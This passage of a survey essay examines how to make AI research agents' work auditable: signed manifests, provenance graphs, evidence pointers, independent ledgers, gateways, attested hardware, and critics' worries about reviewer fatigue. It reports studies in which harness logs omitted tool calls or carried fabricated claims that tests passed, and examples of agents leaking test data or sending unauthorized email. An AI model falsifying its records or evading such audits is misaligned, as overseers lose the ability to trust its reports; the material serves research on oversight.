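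A manifest lists the items in the bundle with their hashes and roles. A signature on the manifest covers all the items, since changing any item would change its hash in the list. For the classifier, a useful manifest would cover at least the following.

| Item | What the manifest records | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hashes of the training images and the held-out images | Look for images that appear in both sets |
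| Code | Hashes of the scripts, and the versions of the software they rely on | Rerun the evaluation |
| New classifier | Hash of the trained model file | Check that this model produces the stored predictions |
| The agent's language model | The provider's name for the version, and its settings | See which model did the work |
| Prompts | The stored text and its hash | See what the company asked for |
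| Results | Hashes of the predictions files and the results table | Recount the correct labels |

The entry for the language model is the weakest. An agent that reaches its model over the internet can't hash the model, so the reviewer has to trust the provider's label.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that stores each query's request, a report on the result and, where relevant, a snapshot of the code. A scientist can follow a claim back to the analyses behind it, reproduce a result, or restart the research from an earlier point. When the team discovered that the system had used test data while developing a model, they found the round responsible, returned to a checkpoint from before it, and reran the affected research. Queen and colleagues also point out that nobody can read millions of lines of logs and code before every decision, which is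 the proponents' practical argument for linking each claim to its evidence.

### Borrowing from software and media

Software companies already have formats for signed statements about files, including a simple one defined in in-toto's *Statement layer specification*. Each statement identifies files by hash and attaches a predicate, which contains whatever the signer asserts about them, such as a description of how someone built them or the result of a security scan. Matching depends only on the hash, so renaming a file has no effect. in-toto maintains a set of predicates for common purposes, and people can propose others, so a bundle for AI research wouldn't need a format of its own.

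If a statement gives hashes from several hash functions, a file counts as a match when any one of the hashes agrees. This makes it easier to change functions, but a reviewer who still accepts a broken function could accept a forged file that matches only under that function. Reviewers therefore have to remove broken functions from the list they accept.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a predicate for recording how a program was built, meaning how a build platform turned source code into a finished package. The record identifies the output by hash and lists the instructions that started the build, the files it used, and the platform that ran it. It can also list by-products such as logs. A training run or an evaluation fits this description fairly well, with the harness in place of the build platform.

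SLSA's *Build* guide divides the guarantees into levels. At level 1, a record exists that helps people catch honest mistakes but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record. Level 3 adds controls that stop one run from influencing another and keep the signing key away from user-defined steps. An AI agent writes and runs its own scripts, so at level 3 none of those scripts could reach the key that signs the record of the agent's work.

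Even at level 3, SLSA relies on the build platform to keep an honest record, and requires only a "best effort" to list the files a build used. It also does not cover code quality or producers who intend harm. A level 3 record could show exactly which script computed 91.2%, but not whether the script measured the right thing.

For pictures, video and audio, C2PA (2025), an industry standards body, describes a signed manifest called a Content Credential. It must contain a hash that ties it to the file and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited". It can also name ingredients, such as an earlier image or the prompt given to an image generator. A valid credential shows that the record is intact and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA acknowledges that the history may be incomplete and that the credential doesn't establish whether the history is true.

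Credentials can also get lost, because platforms that host media may strip the data attached to a file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes two ways to recover them. One is an invisible watermark in the picture or sound itself, which carries a short identifier and the manifest's location. The other is a fingerprint computed from the content, which works as a search key. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint is meant to match a copy even if some of the data differ. Both methods fail unless someone has kept a copy of the manifest online. If the platform also compressed the picture, its data no longer match the hash in the recovered manifest. The viewer then learns which original the picture comes from but can't use the hash to rule out small edits.

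### A graph of the classifier's history

A manifest lists the items but needn't show how they relate. PROV-DM, the W3C's provenance model, does this with a graph. Its nodes are entities, such as files and claims; activities, such as a training run; and agents, meaning the people, organisations or programs responsible. The classifier's history could look like this:

```
training run     used        training images
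training run     generated   new classifier
prediction run   used        new classifier, held-out images
prediction run   generated   predictions file
evaluation run   used        predictions file, correct labels, script
evaluation run   generated   results table
writing step     used        results table
writing step     generated   "91.2% correct"
```

The AI research agent carried out all four activities on behalf of the company's team. Starting at the bottom of the graph, a reviewer can trace the claim to the results table, then to the predictions file, and then to the new classifier and the held-out images. One more step leads to the training images. The reviewer can now compare the training images with the held-out images, and any overlap would expose the leak of 1,100 test images. The graph doesn't flag the overlap, but the reviewer no longer has to work out which files to compare.

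A graph like this can also mislead readers into treating everything upstream of a claim as evidence for it. The distinction between what influenced an output and what supports it is central to Wang and colleagues' survey of agent provenance. Suppose the agent took its learning rate, a setting that controls how quickly a model changes during training, from a recommendation in a forum post. The post influenced the new classifier and perhaps its score, but it is not evidence that the score is 91.2%.

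Their scheme has nine relations, each with a test. Four of them cover most of what a reviewer of the classifier needs.

| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The writing step received the results table | Read the log |
| Depend-on | The training run would have had a different learning rate without the forum post | Remove the post and run the agent again |
| Derive | The 91.2% in the report came from a cell in the results table | Compare the contents |
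| Support | The cell justifies the claim | Read both and judge |

PROV already has Use, Derive, and a weaker form of Depend-on. It has no counterpart to Support because its links describe how things came about, without comparing their contents.

Either relation can hold without the other. If the agent copied 91.2% from the column for three guesses and reported it as the score for one, the claim derives from the table but the table doesn't support it. A table that the agent never opened supports the claim just as well if it holds the right figure.

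Wang and colleagues call it a citation error when the agent cites an item that doesn't support the claim, and an attribution gap when the agent doesn't cite an item that does. The people judging support need to agree beforehand on how strong it has to be, or they will reach different answers about the same claim and item.

Companies deciding what to record can get more Use links from more detailed logging, but logging alone cannot establish Depend-on, which requires running the agent again, or Support, which requires judgement. Wang and colleagues would log individual steps and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun them and on a careful procedure for judging support. Their method also marks "candidate" links, where content flowed from an item to a claim but the record contains no judgement of support. A reviewer could use these as a list of what to check next.

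So far this work mostly provides a vocabulary. None of the 25 benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the full chain from evidence to final answers and later corrections. Wang and colleagues add that several graphs can be defensible accounts of the same run, so even measuring a graph's accuracy remains an open problem.

### Specifying and resolving a pointer

Reviewers don't need the whole graph to check one claim. They need an evidence pointer that a program can follow and test. For the classifier it might contain:

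```
claim      the new classifier labels 91.2% of held-out images correctly
item       SHA-256 hash 7c1e...a94f
location   results.csv in the bundle; second copy in the company archive
part       row 2, columns "model" and "best guess correct"
quoted     "new", "0.912"
```

The hash identifies the item, the location lists places to look for it, and the last two lines identify the relevant part. For a document, that part would be a page or paragraph, and the quotation would be a sentence from it. Including the column heading adds a few characters and would make the mistake about three guesses easy to see.

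To resolve the pointer, a program takes these steps:

1. Fetch the item from each listed location in turn. If no location has it, return "missing".
2. Compute the hash of each copy and compare it with the hash in the pointer. If no copy matches, return "changed".
3. Go to the stated part of the matching copy and look for the quotation. If it is there, return "found" and show it with its surroundings. If not, return "missing" and report that the file itself is intact.

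The last detail matters because a missing file and a missing quotation suggest different problems. A missing file may only mean poor storage. If the file is intact but doesn't contain the quotation, whoever made the pointer made a mistake or invented the evidence. A pointer that quotes the new classifier's row but gives the hash of the old classifier's predictions file would fail in the second way, and no person would need to open the file to find out.

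"Found" means only that the quoted text is at the location given by the pointer. Someone still has to decide whether the text supports the claim, but they no longer have to search for it. In the worked example, removing the search made the check worthwhile.

For each document, a bundle should keep the extracted text alongside the original and give the hash of both, because errors in extraction could make a genuine quotation impossible to find. Martin-Boyle and colleagues extracted the text of their papers with a program, then checked it against the originals for such errors, looking for damaged mathematical notation, lost paragraph boundaries and words hyphenated across lines.

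### Why a web link isn't enough

An ordinary web link gives only a page's location. The page may later change, move or disappear, and some sites show different content to different visitors. A reviewer who opens the link a year later and finds no support for the claim can't tell whether the agent misread the page or the page changed. If the harness saved a copy when the agent read the page, the reviewer can check the claim against that copy.

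SLSA addresses the same problem in software. A build may request the latest version of some code, which changes whenever a programmer updates it. The record therefore contains both the original request and the hash of the exact version the build received. An agent's pointer can likewise include the live address for context and the hash of the saved page for checking.

The live page is still useful because it may carry a correction or retraction that appeared after the agent's visit, which a reviewer who sees only the stored copy would miss. The stored copy also doesn't prove that the website ever served that page. If the agent could write to the bundle, it could have fabricated the page.

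### Runs that don't repeat and files that pile up

Critics object that AI work is hard to reproduce. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and providers change or withdraw models, so the same prompt may produce a different report next month. Proponents answer that a reviewer rarely needs to repeat the whole run. The bundle stores what the agent produced the first time, so recounting the correct labels in the predictions file should give 4,560 every time. Retraining the classifier would probably give a slightly different score, which is fine if it is near 91.2% and worrying if it is near 88.7%.

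This answer works for checking whether evidence supports a claim, but not for checking whether it influenced the agent. If a reviewer removes the forum post and the agent picks a different learning rate, the post may have influenced the original choice, or the agent's choice may vary from run to run anyway. To tell which, the reviewer would need several runs with the post and several without it, and each run costs money.

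Storage is more manageable. If the 5,000 held-out images take up 100 kilobytes each, the set is 500 megabytes, and saving a separate copy for each of 100 training runs would take 50 gigabytes. Naming items by hash avoids this, because all 100 manifests can refer to a single stored copy. It is also sensible to follow SLSA's advice on by-products and keep files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce, rather than every intermediate file. A company that follows this advice should still keep anything that a claim points to, however easy it seems to recreate.

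### Confidential material and deletion

The evidence for a claim may include customer records, trade secrets or passwords that the agent came across. Hashes let a company commit to such files without publishing them. Wang and colleagues go further and suggest sealing only the structure of a record (the steps, their order and the links between them), which may be enough to expose deletions and reordering without revealing the contents. C2PA allows a manifest update to redact an earlier assertion without changing the media file.

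None of this helps a reviewer who needs to read the evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selective disclosure can remove what a verifier would check. By Fok and Weld's argument, a link that the reviewer can't open adds almost nothing. The workable compromise is to give a few trusted reviewers the full bundle and everyone else the hashes. Outsiders then depend on those reviewers' judgement, but they can confirm that everyone is discussing the same files.

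Duties to delete personal data are harder to meet. Keeping the data outside the log and only a hash inside it helps, but a plain hash can reveal short pieces of information. If the log contains the hash of a date of birth, anyone can hash the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and see which matches.

The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the company joins to the record before hashing it:

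log entry = H(salt ‖ record).

The company uses a new salt for each record and stores it with the record, outside the log. As long as both exist, a reviewer can recompute the entry and confirm that the record is the original. To delete the record, the company erases it and its salt. After that, someone who guesses the right date of birth can't confirm it without also guessing the salt, which is infeasible. The log entry does not change, so the hash chain and all the checkpoints remain valid.

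This only works if no other copy of the information survives. A manifest that identifies the record by its plain hash would recreate the problem, and a pointer that quotes the record contains the data itself. The company should therefore also keep manifests and pointers for personal data outside the permanent log, where it can delete or reissue them.

After evidence is deleted, its pointer returns "missing", and the reviewer can't tell whether the company was meeting a legal duty or getting rid of something embarrassing. A partial solution is for someone to check the claim before the deletion and sign a note of the result. SLSA has a similar format for summarising the verification of a piece of software. Later reviewers would have to trust the signer, since they couldn't repeat the check.

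## The case for a record the AI system does not write

Sealing and linking apply only to what the agent and its harness stored. If the agent trained the new classifier twice and the harness logged only the successful run, a reviewer could match every hash and follow every pointer without learning about the failed run. Some researchers conclude that who writes a record matters more than how it is sealed. They want at least part of the trail to come from a writer that neither the agent nor its team controls.

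### Claims that an auditor can check

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, starts from the claims that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because it leaves open which emails count and what approval means. Zhao calls a claim auditable once someone has specified four things, before reaching any verdict:

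1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

The list adapts a practice of professional auditors, who check before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. The rule allows three verdicts. A claim is CONTRADICTED if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is SUPPORTED if they show that every action was recorded and complied with the policy. Otherwise it is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor names the missing record.

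Zhao's worked example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The auditable version of the firm's claim is only that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires each such email to be covered by a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

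Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, and the authorization server writes another, which lists the grants. The mail gateway, the software that every external email must pass through, writes the third. It records deliveries and computes its own hash of each attachment. Other teams run the server and the gateway.

| Email | What the logs contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| To outside counsel, 4 March | The agent's log names a grant, the server logged a person's approval of it, and the gateway logged a delivery with the same recipient and hash | Met the policy |
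| To a press address, 6 March | The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window, the gateway logged the delivery, and the server's complete log has no matching grant | Broke the policy, so the March claim is CONTRADICTED |
| A third email | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | UNDECIDABLE |
| A fourth email | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry and the server has no grant | UNDECIDABLE, since a person may have used the account |

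The chat confirmation doesn't establish that the email of 6 March was authorized, because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation and it isn't a grant of permission. The fourth email matters most for sealing because it was missing from the agent's log, even though the firm had signed and hash-chained the log and it passed verification. Only the gateway's record revealed the omission.

### Why a seal can't supply a missing entry

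Zhao uses a simple model to prove that this problem is general. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may leave actions out, but never invents any. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their logs. If an independent log attributes an approval to someone's account, the account's holder gave the approval.

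Take the claim that the classifier report mentions every training run, and compare two possible histories:

```
history A   one run, which the report mentions       log L   claim true
history B   two runs, one of them never mentioned    log L   claim false
```

In history B the harness omitted the failed run, so both histories have the same log. A rule that reads only the log must therefore return the same verdict for both. SUPPORTED would be wrong for history B and CONTRADICTED would be wrong for history A, so a sound rule, meaning one that never returns either verdict wrongly, can only return UNDECIDABLE. More generally, if the audited party could always omit a violation and leave the same record as if none had occurred, no sound rule can return SUPPORTED from that record.

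Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help distinguish the two histories, because they cover the entries that the audited party submitted, which are the same in both. Approvals have the same problem. The records can't show that anyone approved that email if only the agent's side recorded the approval, or if the independent log leaves out the recipient.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao extends, grades a log's integrity from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. It measures completeness separately, as the share of relevant actions the log contains. A log that omits the failed training run could therefore still earn the top grade for integrity.

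Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and adds each decision to a hash chain. In one configuration, the database reported a record as saved shortly before it was on disk. Crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification because a chain that loses its newest entries is still valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a signed log with the same weakness, because nothing in it records how long the log should be. A checkpoint held elsewhere would help only with entries it already covers.

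Shaw tested the safer setting by injecting 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The chain contained every decision that a client received, but it also contained decisions that came too late or never reached the client. An auditor therefore can't treat a recorded permission as proof that the agent acted on it.

The proofs also show that refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. A single authenticated email and a complete log of grants that doesn't cover it are enough to refute the March claim, even if other logs are missing. Supporting the claim requires records that would have exposed any violating email from the whole month.

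The model makes strong assumptions that can fail in practice. Gateways have bugs, people share passwords, and some harnesses log events that never happened, which violates the assumption that the audited party invents nothing. Dropping that assumption wouldn't make SUPPORTED easier to reach, because it only adds histories consistent with the same log. But it would weaken some refutations, because the agent's own entry is part of the evidence that it sent the email of 6 March.

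A sound rule must also never be wrong, which is a higher standard than most reviewers need. A reviewer who accepts a small chance of error might reasonably rely on a harness with a good track record. How much this matters depends on how often harness logs have gaps, which Zhao didn't test.

### What harnesses leave out

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Only three kept an append-only log, which the software itself wrote, and one of those added a checksum that it also computed itself. A language model made these judgements, citing the file and line each time, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. Human judges re-examined only the disputed case and sided with the first model, which had given that framework no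 credit. The sample excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

They then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own log and modified it to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a made-up statement from the agent that it had re-run the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

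They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It handles calls with an unsupported argument the same way. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 runs. Everything in those records was genuine, and nothing in them indicated that calls were missing.

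Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reviewer who trusted a randomly chosen log would usually be right, but couldn't tell from the log whether it was misleading.

### Comparing two accounts of a run

Whatever a harness logs, it has to call the model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues add a second logger outside the harness at both points. It records every request to the model and every reply. On the computer, it records every program that starts, the program's exit code (a number that indicates whether it succeeded), and every file that changes. This second log is itself hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

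A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

- The query looks for items in the ledger that the record lacks. These are omissions, such as SWE-agent's dropped tool calls.
- The reverse check looks for items in the record that the ledger never captured. These are fabrications or rewrites, such as the invented sentence about passing tests.

The comparison needs a short set of rules for each log format, and exemptions for text that a harness itself legitimately writes. It does not require judging whether a record looks suspicious.

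The two checks found every falsehood in the 28 runs in which aider wrote something false. For a harder test, the researchers copied genuine records and, in each copy, removed one item, changed one or added one that never happened. They then ran each check on one record at a time, without the original, as an auditor would.

| Records | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Total found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
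|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, with rules fixed before the runs | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, added later under the same rules | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the first row makes the check look better than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check flags 37 of the 115 clean records. The second row is the best evidence because the researchers committed to every rule before the records existed. The query reported findings on 15 of those 84 clean records, but every finding was a real omission by SWE-agent. In the last row, the scoring script chosen in advance couldn't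 properly read one harness's database and found only three of that harness's eight omissions, so the figure of 21 comes from a corrected reading.

A check that never raises a false alarm might be too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, and the check flagged all 199. They also tested the checks against an AI adversary that knew the rules, and repaired the one gap this exposed.

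In another experiment, the harness changed the output of a failing test to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result also entered the model side of the ledger. The environment side still had the test program's exit code, which contradicted the false pass in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failure. Checking the exit code caused no false alarms in the 14 runs without tampering.

### How well people and AI models read the same records

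A mechanical comparison needs a second record, and most reviewers have only one. To see what reviewers could do with a single record, Dai and colleagues gave the harness's records to three AI examiners: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each examiner also received two items from outside the harness, the failing test's output before the run and the code changes at the end. It had to name the fault the agent was fixing and decide whether anyone had altered the record.

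With the records, the examiners named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs respectively, compared with 17%, 14% and 3% when they saw only the final code. The two outside items account for part of this gain, since Sonnet named the fault in 64% of runs from those alone. But with the harness's record and neither outside item, Sonnet again reached 91%. Five human volunteers, each reading one record per task, identified the fault by majority vote in 11 of 14 tasks. A log that only the harness wrote can help a reviewer a great deal if it happens to be accurate.

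Detecting alterations was much harder. The readers judged 115 altered records and the 115 clean originals, and on the human panel three people judged each copy. In the table, a hit is an altered record that was called altered, and the last two columns show sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the study's counts.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Right answers (of 230) | d′ | c |
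|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 165 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 165 | 1.25 | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 148 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% | 146 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Gemini caught by far the most alterations, 42 more than Sonnet, but it also raised 42 more false alarms, so the two gave the same number of right answers. Gemini's sensitivity was, if anything, lower than Sonnet's, although with 115 pairs the difference could easily be chance. The human panel caught the fewest alterations, but its sensitivity was slightly higher than DeepSeek's because it rarely flagged a clean record as altered.

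The researchers had replaced repeated text in some records with placeholders, which added about ten points to Gemini's false-alarm rate. They had also refined their alterations until a Claude model, shown both copies side by side, couldn't reliably pick the altered one. The results therefore apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would probably be easier to catch.

The readers could barely tell records with omissions from honest ones. Sonnet and DeepSeek also read the records from the runs in which aider wrote falsely, and the researchers asked them directly whether each record was faithful. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected honest records more often than incomplete ones. This fits the same-records argument, since a clean omission leaves little to notice.

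The invented sentence was easier to catch. It described a test run, but none of the 14 records contained output from that run, and Sonnet flagged the sentence in all of them. When asked only what had happened in the run, however, Sonnet repeated the sentence every time as the agent's own report.

The examiners also overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent. They labelled 87%, 96% and 94% of their citations as resting on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule that traced each passage to its author gave 69%, 41% and 48%, even though it counted tool output filed by the harness as coming from elsewhere.

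Giving the examiners the outside ledger barely changed their answers. On the main set of runs, the share of runs in which they named the fault changed by at most two percentage points. On the GPT-5.5 runs, Sonnet's share fell by six points. The ledger sometimes led to wrong answers. In two of the runs with a falsified test result, the fault remained at the end. Sonnet correctly reported this when it had only the record, but it reported the fault as fixed when it also had the ledger, which contained the same false result.

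Dai and colleagues didn't ask the examiners to look for alterations using the ledger, so it might have helped with that. Their results support having software compare the two accounts and show a human reviewer the differences, rather than giving the reviewer a second long log to read. They didn't test whether reviewers given a list of the differences would catch more errors.

### Where the evidence is thin

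All 14 tasks were coding problems, and each run lasted at most seven minutes. An agent that works for days across many machines would give a harness more opportunities to act without the ledger recording it. The study covered five harnesses. The human readers were volunteers whom the researchers knew and thanked with a drink. Professional auditors might do better, or they might give up sooner if the log were a hundred times as long.

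The ledger also has gaps. A run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the model side can't capture it, and the environment side has only the exit code. If that output were the table containing 91.2%, a harness could change the figure in its own record without either check detecting it.

The design also assumes that the operator, who runs the ledger, is honest. As a safeguard, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the runs with pre-committed rules, and every copy matched exactly. A customer who distrusts the operator can therefore check the ledger against records the operator doesn't control, but only if the provider keeps copies. For the two harnesses the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls.

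### Gateways, receipts and operating systems

Few companies have a purpose-built ledger, but many could get a second record from software they already run. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording at a gateway between the agent and its tools, because the agent's own software may be misconfigured or malicious. The delay can be small. Nian and colleagues found that checking and recording each action before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Throughput may be a bigger constraint. In Shaw's laptop tests, where the service had to save every decision before answering, one customer's agents could sustain a median of only 58.5 decisions a second.

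Companies also have to decide what happens when the recorder fails. In the product Shaw tested, the strict setting blocks any action the service can't record. The default setting lets the action proceed and notes the gap, so work can continue but the auditor has less evidence.

A gateway records only what passes through it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lists three ways to stop an agent from bypassing it. The weakest is to scan the agent's configuration for tools that bypass the gateway. A stronger one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep every password and key at the gateway, so that a call that bypasses it lacks the credentials it needs.

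*Agent Authenticator* (2026) also relies on keys. A separate program signs every call that needs a credential and writes its own record of the call. Editing a local file needs no credential, so the program can only store the harness's account of the edit, which it labels "runtime-reported". If the agent retrained the classifier on the company's own machine, a record of credentialed calls could miss the failed run, but a log of every program that started would include it.

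The service that an agent calls can also write the record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each call, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor the company running it has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. However, an agent that never calls the service leaves no receipt, and a service that colludes with that company can sign a false one. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to take part.

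When an agent works on a single machine, the operating system can keep the second record. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks the programs an agent starts and the files they touch, assuming the agent hasn't taken control of the operating system's core. However, *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) reports that monitoring a wide range of system activity produces very large logs and loses a considerable number of entries. Keeping the record independent of the agent therefore doesn't guarantee that it is complete, as Zhao's proofs require it to be.

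### Attested hardware

All of these recorders are software, and whoever controls the machine might replace them. Attested hardware addresses this with a chip or a protected part of a processor that measures the software on the machine and signs the result. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a harness's log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and attestation to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals. The proposal works as follows:

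1. As the machine starts, the chip combines the hashes of the software components, ideally including the AI model, into a set of stored values. Loading anything different changes the values.
2. After the agent acts, the chip receives a hash of the recorded outcome together with a fresh random number from the auditor.
3. The chip signs both, along with its stored values.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the values with those of the approved software.

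If the company swapped the model, the values wouldn't match. If it reused an old signature, the random number would be wrong, and if it changed the outcome, the hash would be different. Sokolov tried all three on an emulated chip, with a stand-in for the model file, and the checks detected each one. This shows that the procedure works, but not how secure a real chip would be.

Attestation shows which software wrote the log, but not whether that software records everything. An unmodified copy of SWE-agent would pass attestation and still leave tool calls out of the log. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) extends the measurements to the agent's code, its models, the user's input and the final result. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an attested agent can gain new tools without anyone noticing, and that attesting single runs doesn't produce an audit trail across several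 agents.

Protected hardware is slower and more expensive than a gateway. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent and a guardrail (a program that screens the agent's behaviour) inside protected hardware. Responses and guardrail checks took 25–38% longer, and each signed proof added about 100 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the protected area needed more memory. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which ran safety tests of language models in protected hardware, reported high overheads on ordinary processors and estimated that suitable graphics chips might bring the cost down to about five times normal.

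Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly do not require special hardware, but they take about 120 seconds per interaction, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. That delay may be tolerable for a large payment, but a coding agent that calls its model hundreds of times would spend hours waiting for proofs.

Attestation also requires trust in the hardware's maker or the cloud company that runs it. *Attestable Audits* suggests repeating a run on hardware from several vendors so that each party can choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then expose the confidential data. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as evidence of safety, because a developer can run the approved guardrail and still find ways to get harmful output past it.

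## The case that records reassure reviewers without helping them

Suppose the company does everything that advocates of better records ask. It seals the classifier log, links each claim to a stored file, and has a separate system list every training run. The reviewer still has to open two file lists and notice that 1,100 test images were also in the training set. Sceptics doubt that many reviewers will, and some think a good-looking record makes it less likely. Their case combines points from several critics:

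1. Reviewers have much less time than careful checking takes.
2. A detailed record looks like diligence, whether or not anyone has read it.
3. People check less when a system usually works and seems to have been checked already.
4. When an error gets through, the blame falls on the reviewer who approved the work and who could not realistically have caught it.

The sceptics therefore conclude that adding a record makes everyone more confident without stopping more errors, and that it shields the people who chose the AI system.

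### More work than anyone can read

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than people can meaningfully review them. The person supervising an agent is usually also its user, who has work to finish while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. Agents often stop to ask for permission, and people who see these requests repeatedly develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

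If a company's agents deliver 80 reports a day with 30 claims each, reviewers have 2,400 claims to check. At 15 minutes a claim, that takes 600 hours, or 75 people working eight-hour days. Links that cut each check to one minute would reduce this to five people, but few checks that involve any judgement are that quick.

Defenders of records reply that a company can limit the load. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, recommends a maximum review load per person, set separately for each risk level. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. If only three claims in each of the 80 reports could affect an important decision, checking each for 15 minutes takes 60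 hours, which eight people can manage.

This is a good answer where managers accept it. But companies buy agents largely for their speed, and a cap reduces it. Reid and colleagues don't say how high the cap should be, and they recommend their controls without testing them.

### A record that looks like diligence

The worry about empty checking is older than AI agents. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power examines the spread of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as it moved beyond company accounts into medicine, teaching and environmental policy. Power argues that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver, and that the way audits produce assurance is open to question. Audits can also do harm by imposing the values of auditing on an organisation, which learns to present its work in a form that auditors can check.

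A company with AI agents could easily go the same way. The share of reports that come with a complete evidence bundle is much easier to measure than the share of claims that are right, and a manager can raise the first figure to 100% without anyone opening a bundle. Power's book is about institutions, so it gives a reason to expect this behaviour but doesn't show how an individual reviewer reacts to a record.

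Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the belief that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. Several of the ten limits they describe apply to evidence trails. An organisation can bury a damaging document by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and it leaves individuals to find the information and work out what it means. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions connected to a system as well as its inner workings. The classifier log might show how the agent computed 91.2%, but not who decided that 91.2% was good enough or what happens when the classifier is wrong.

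Defenders answer that poor presentation is no argument against keeping records. The reams of paper would be far more useful as searchable files linked from each claim. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group and summarise traces.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They consider better tools and richer logs necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that they can settle a reader's opinion before the reader has examined anything, and that no interface can fully eliminate fatigue in a long session. An AI-written summary of a trace is also an AI output that somebody has to check. The defenders are right that a bad interface is a reason to build a better one, but they still have to show that reviewers who use it catch more errors.

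### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking independently. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a reviewer never compares the image lists because an automatic check raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the system despite evidence against it. A reviewer might approve the claim because "91.2%" has a green "verified" mark beside it, even though the column heading on the same screen shows that the figure allows three guesses per image.

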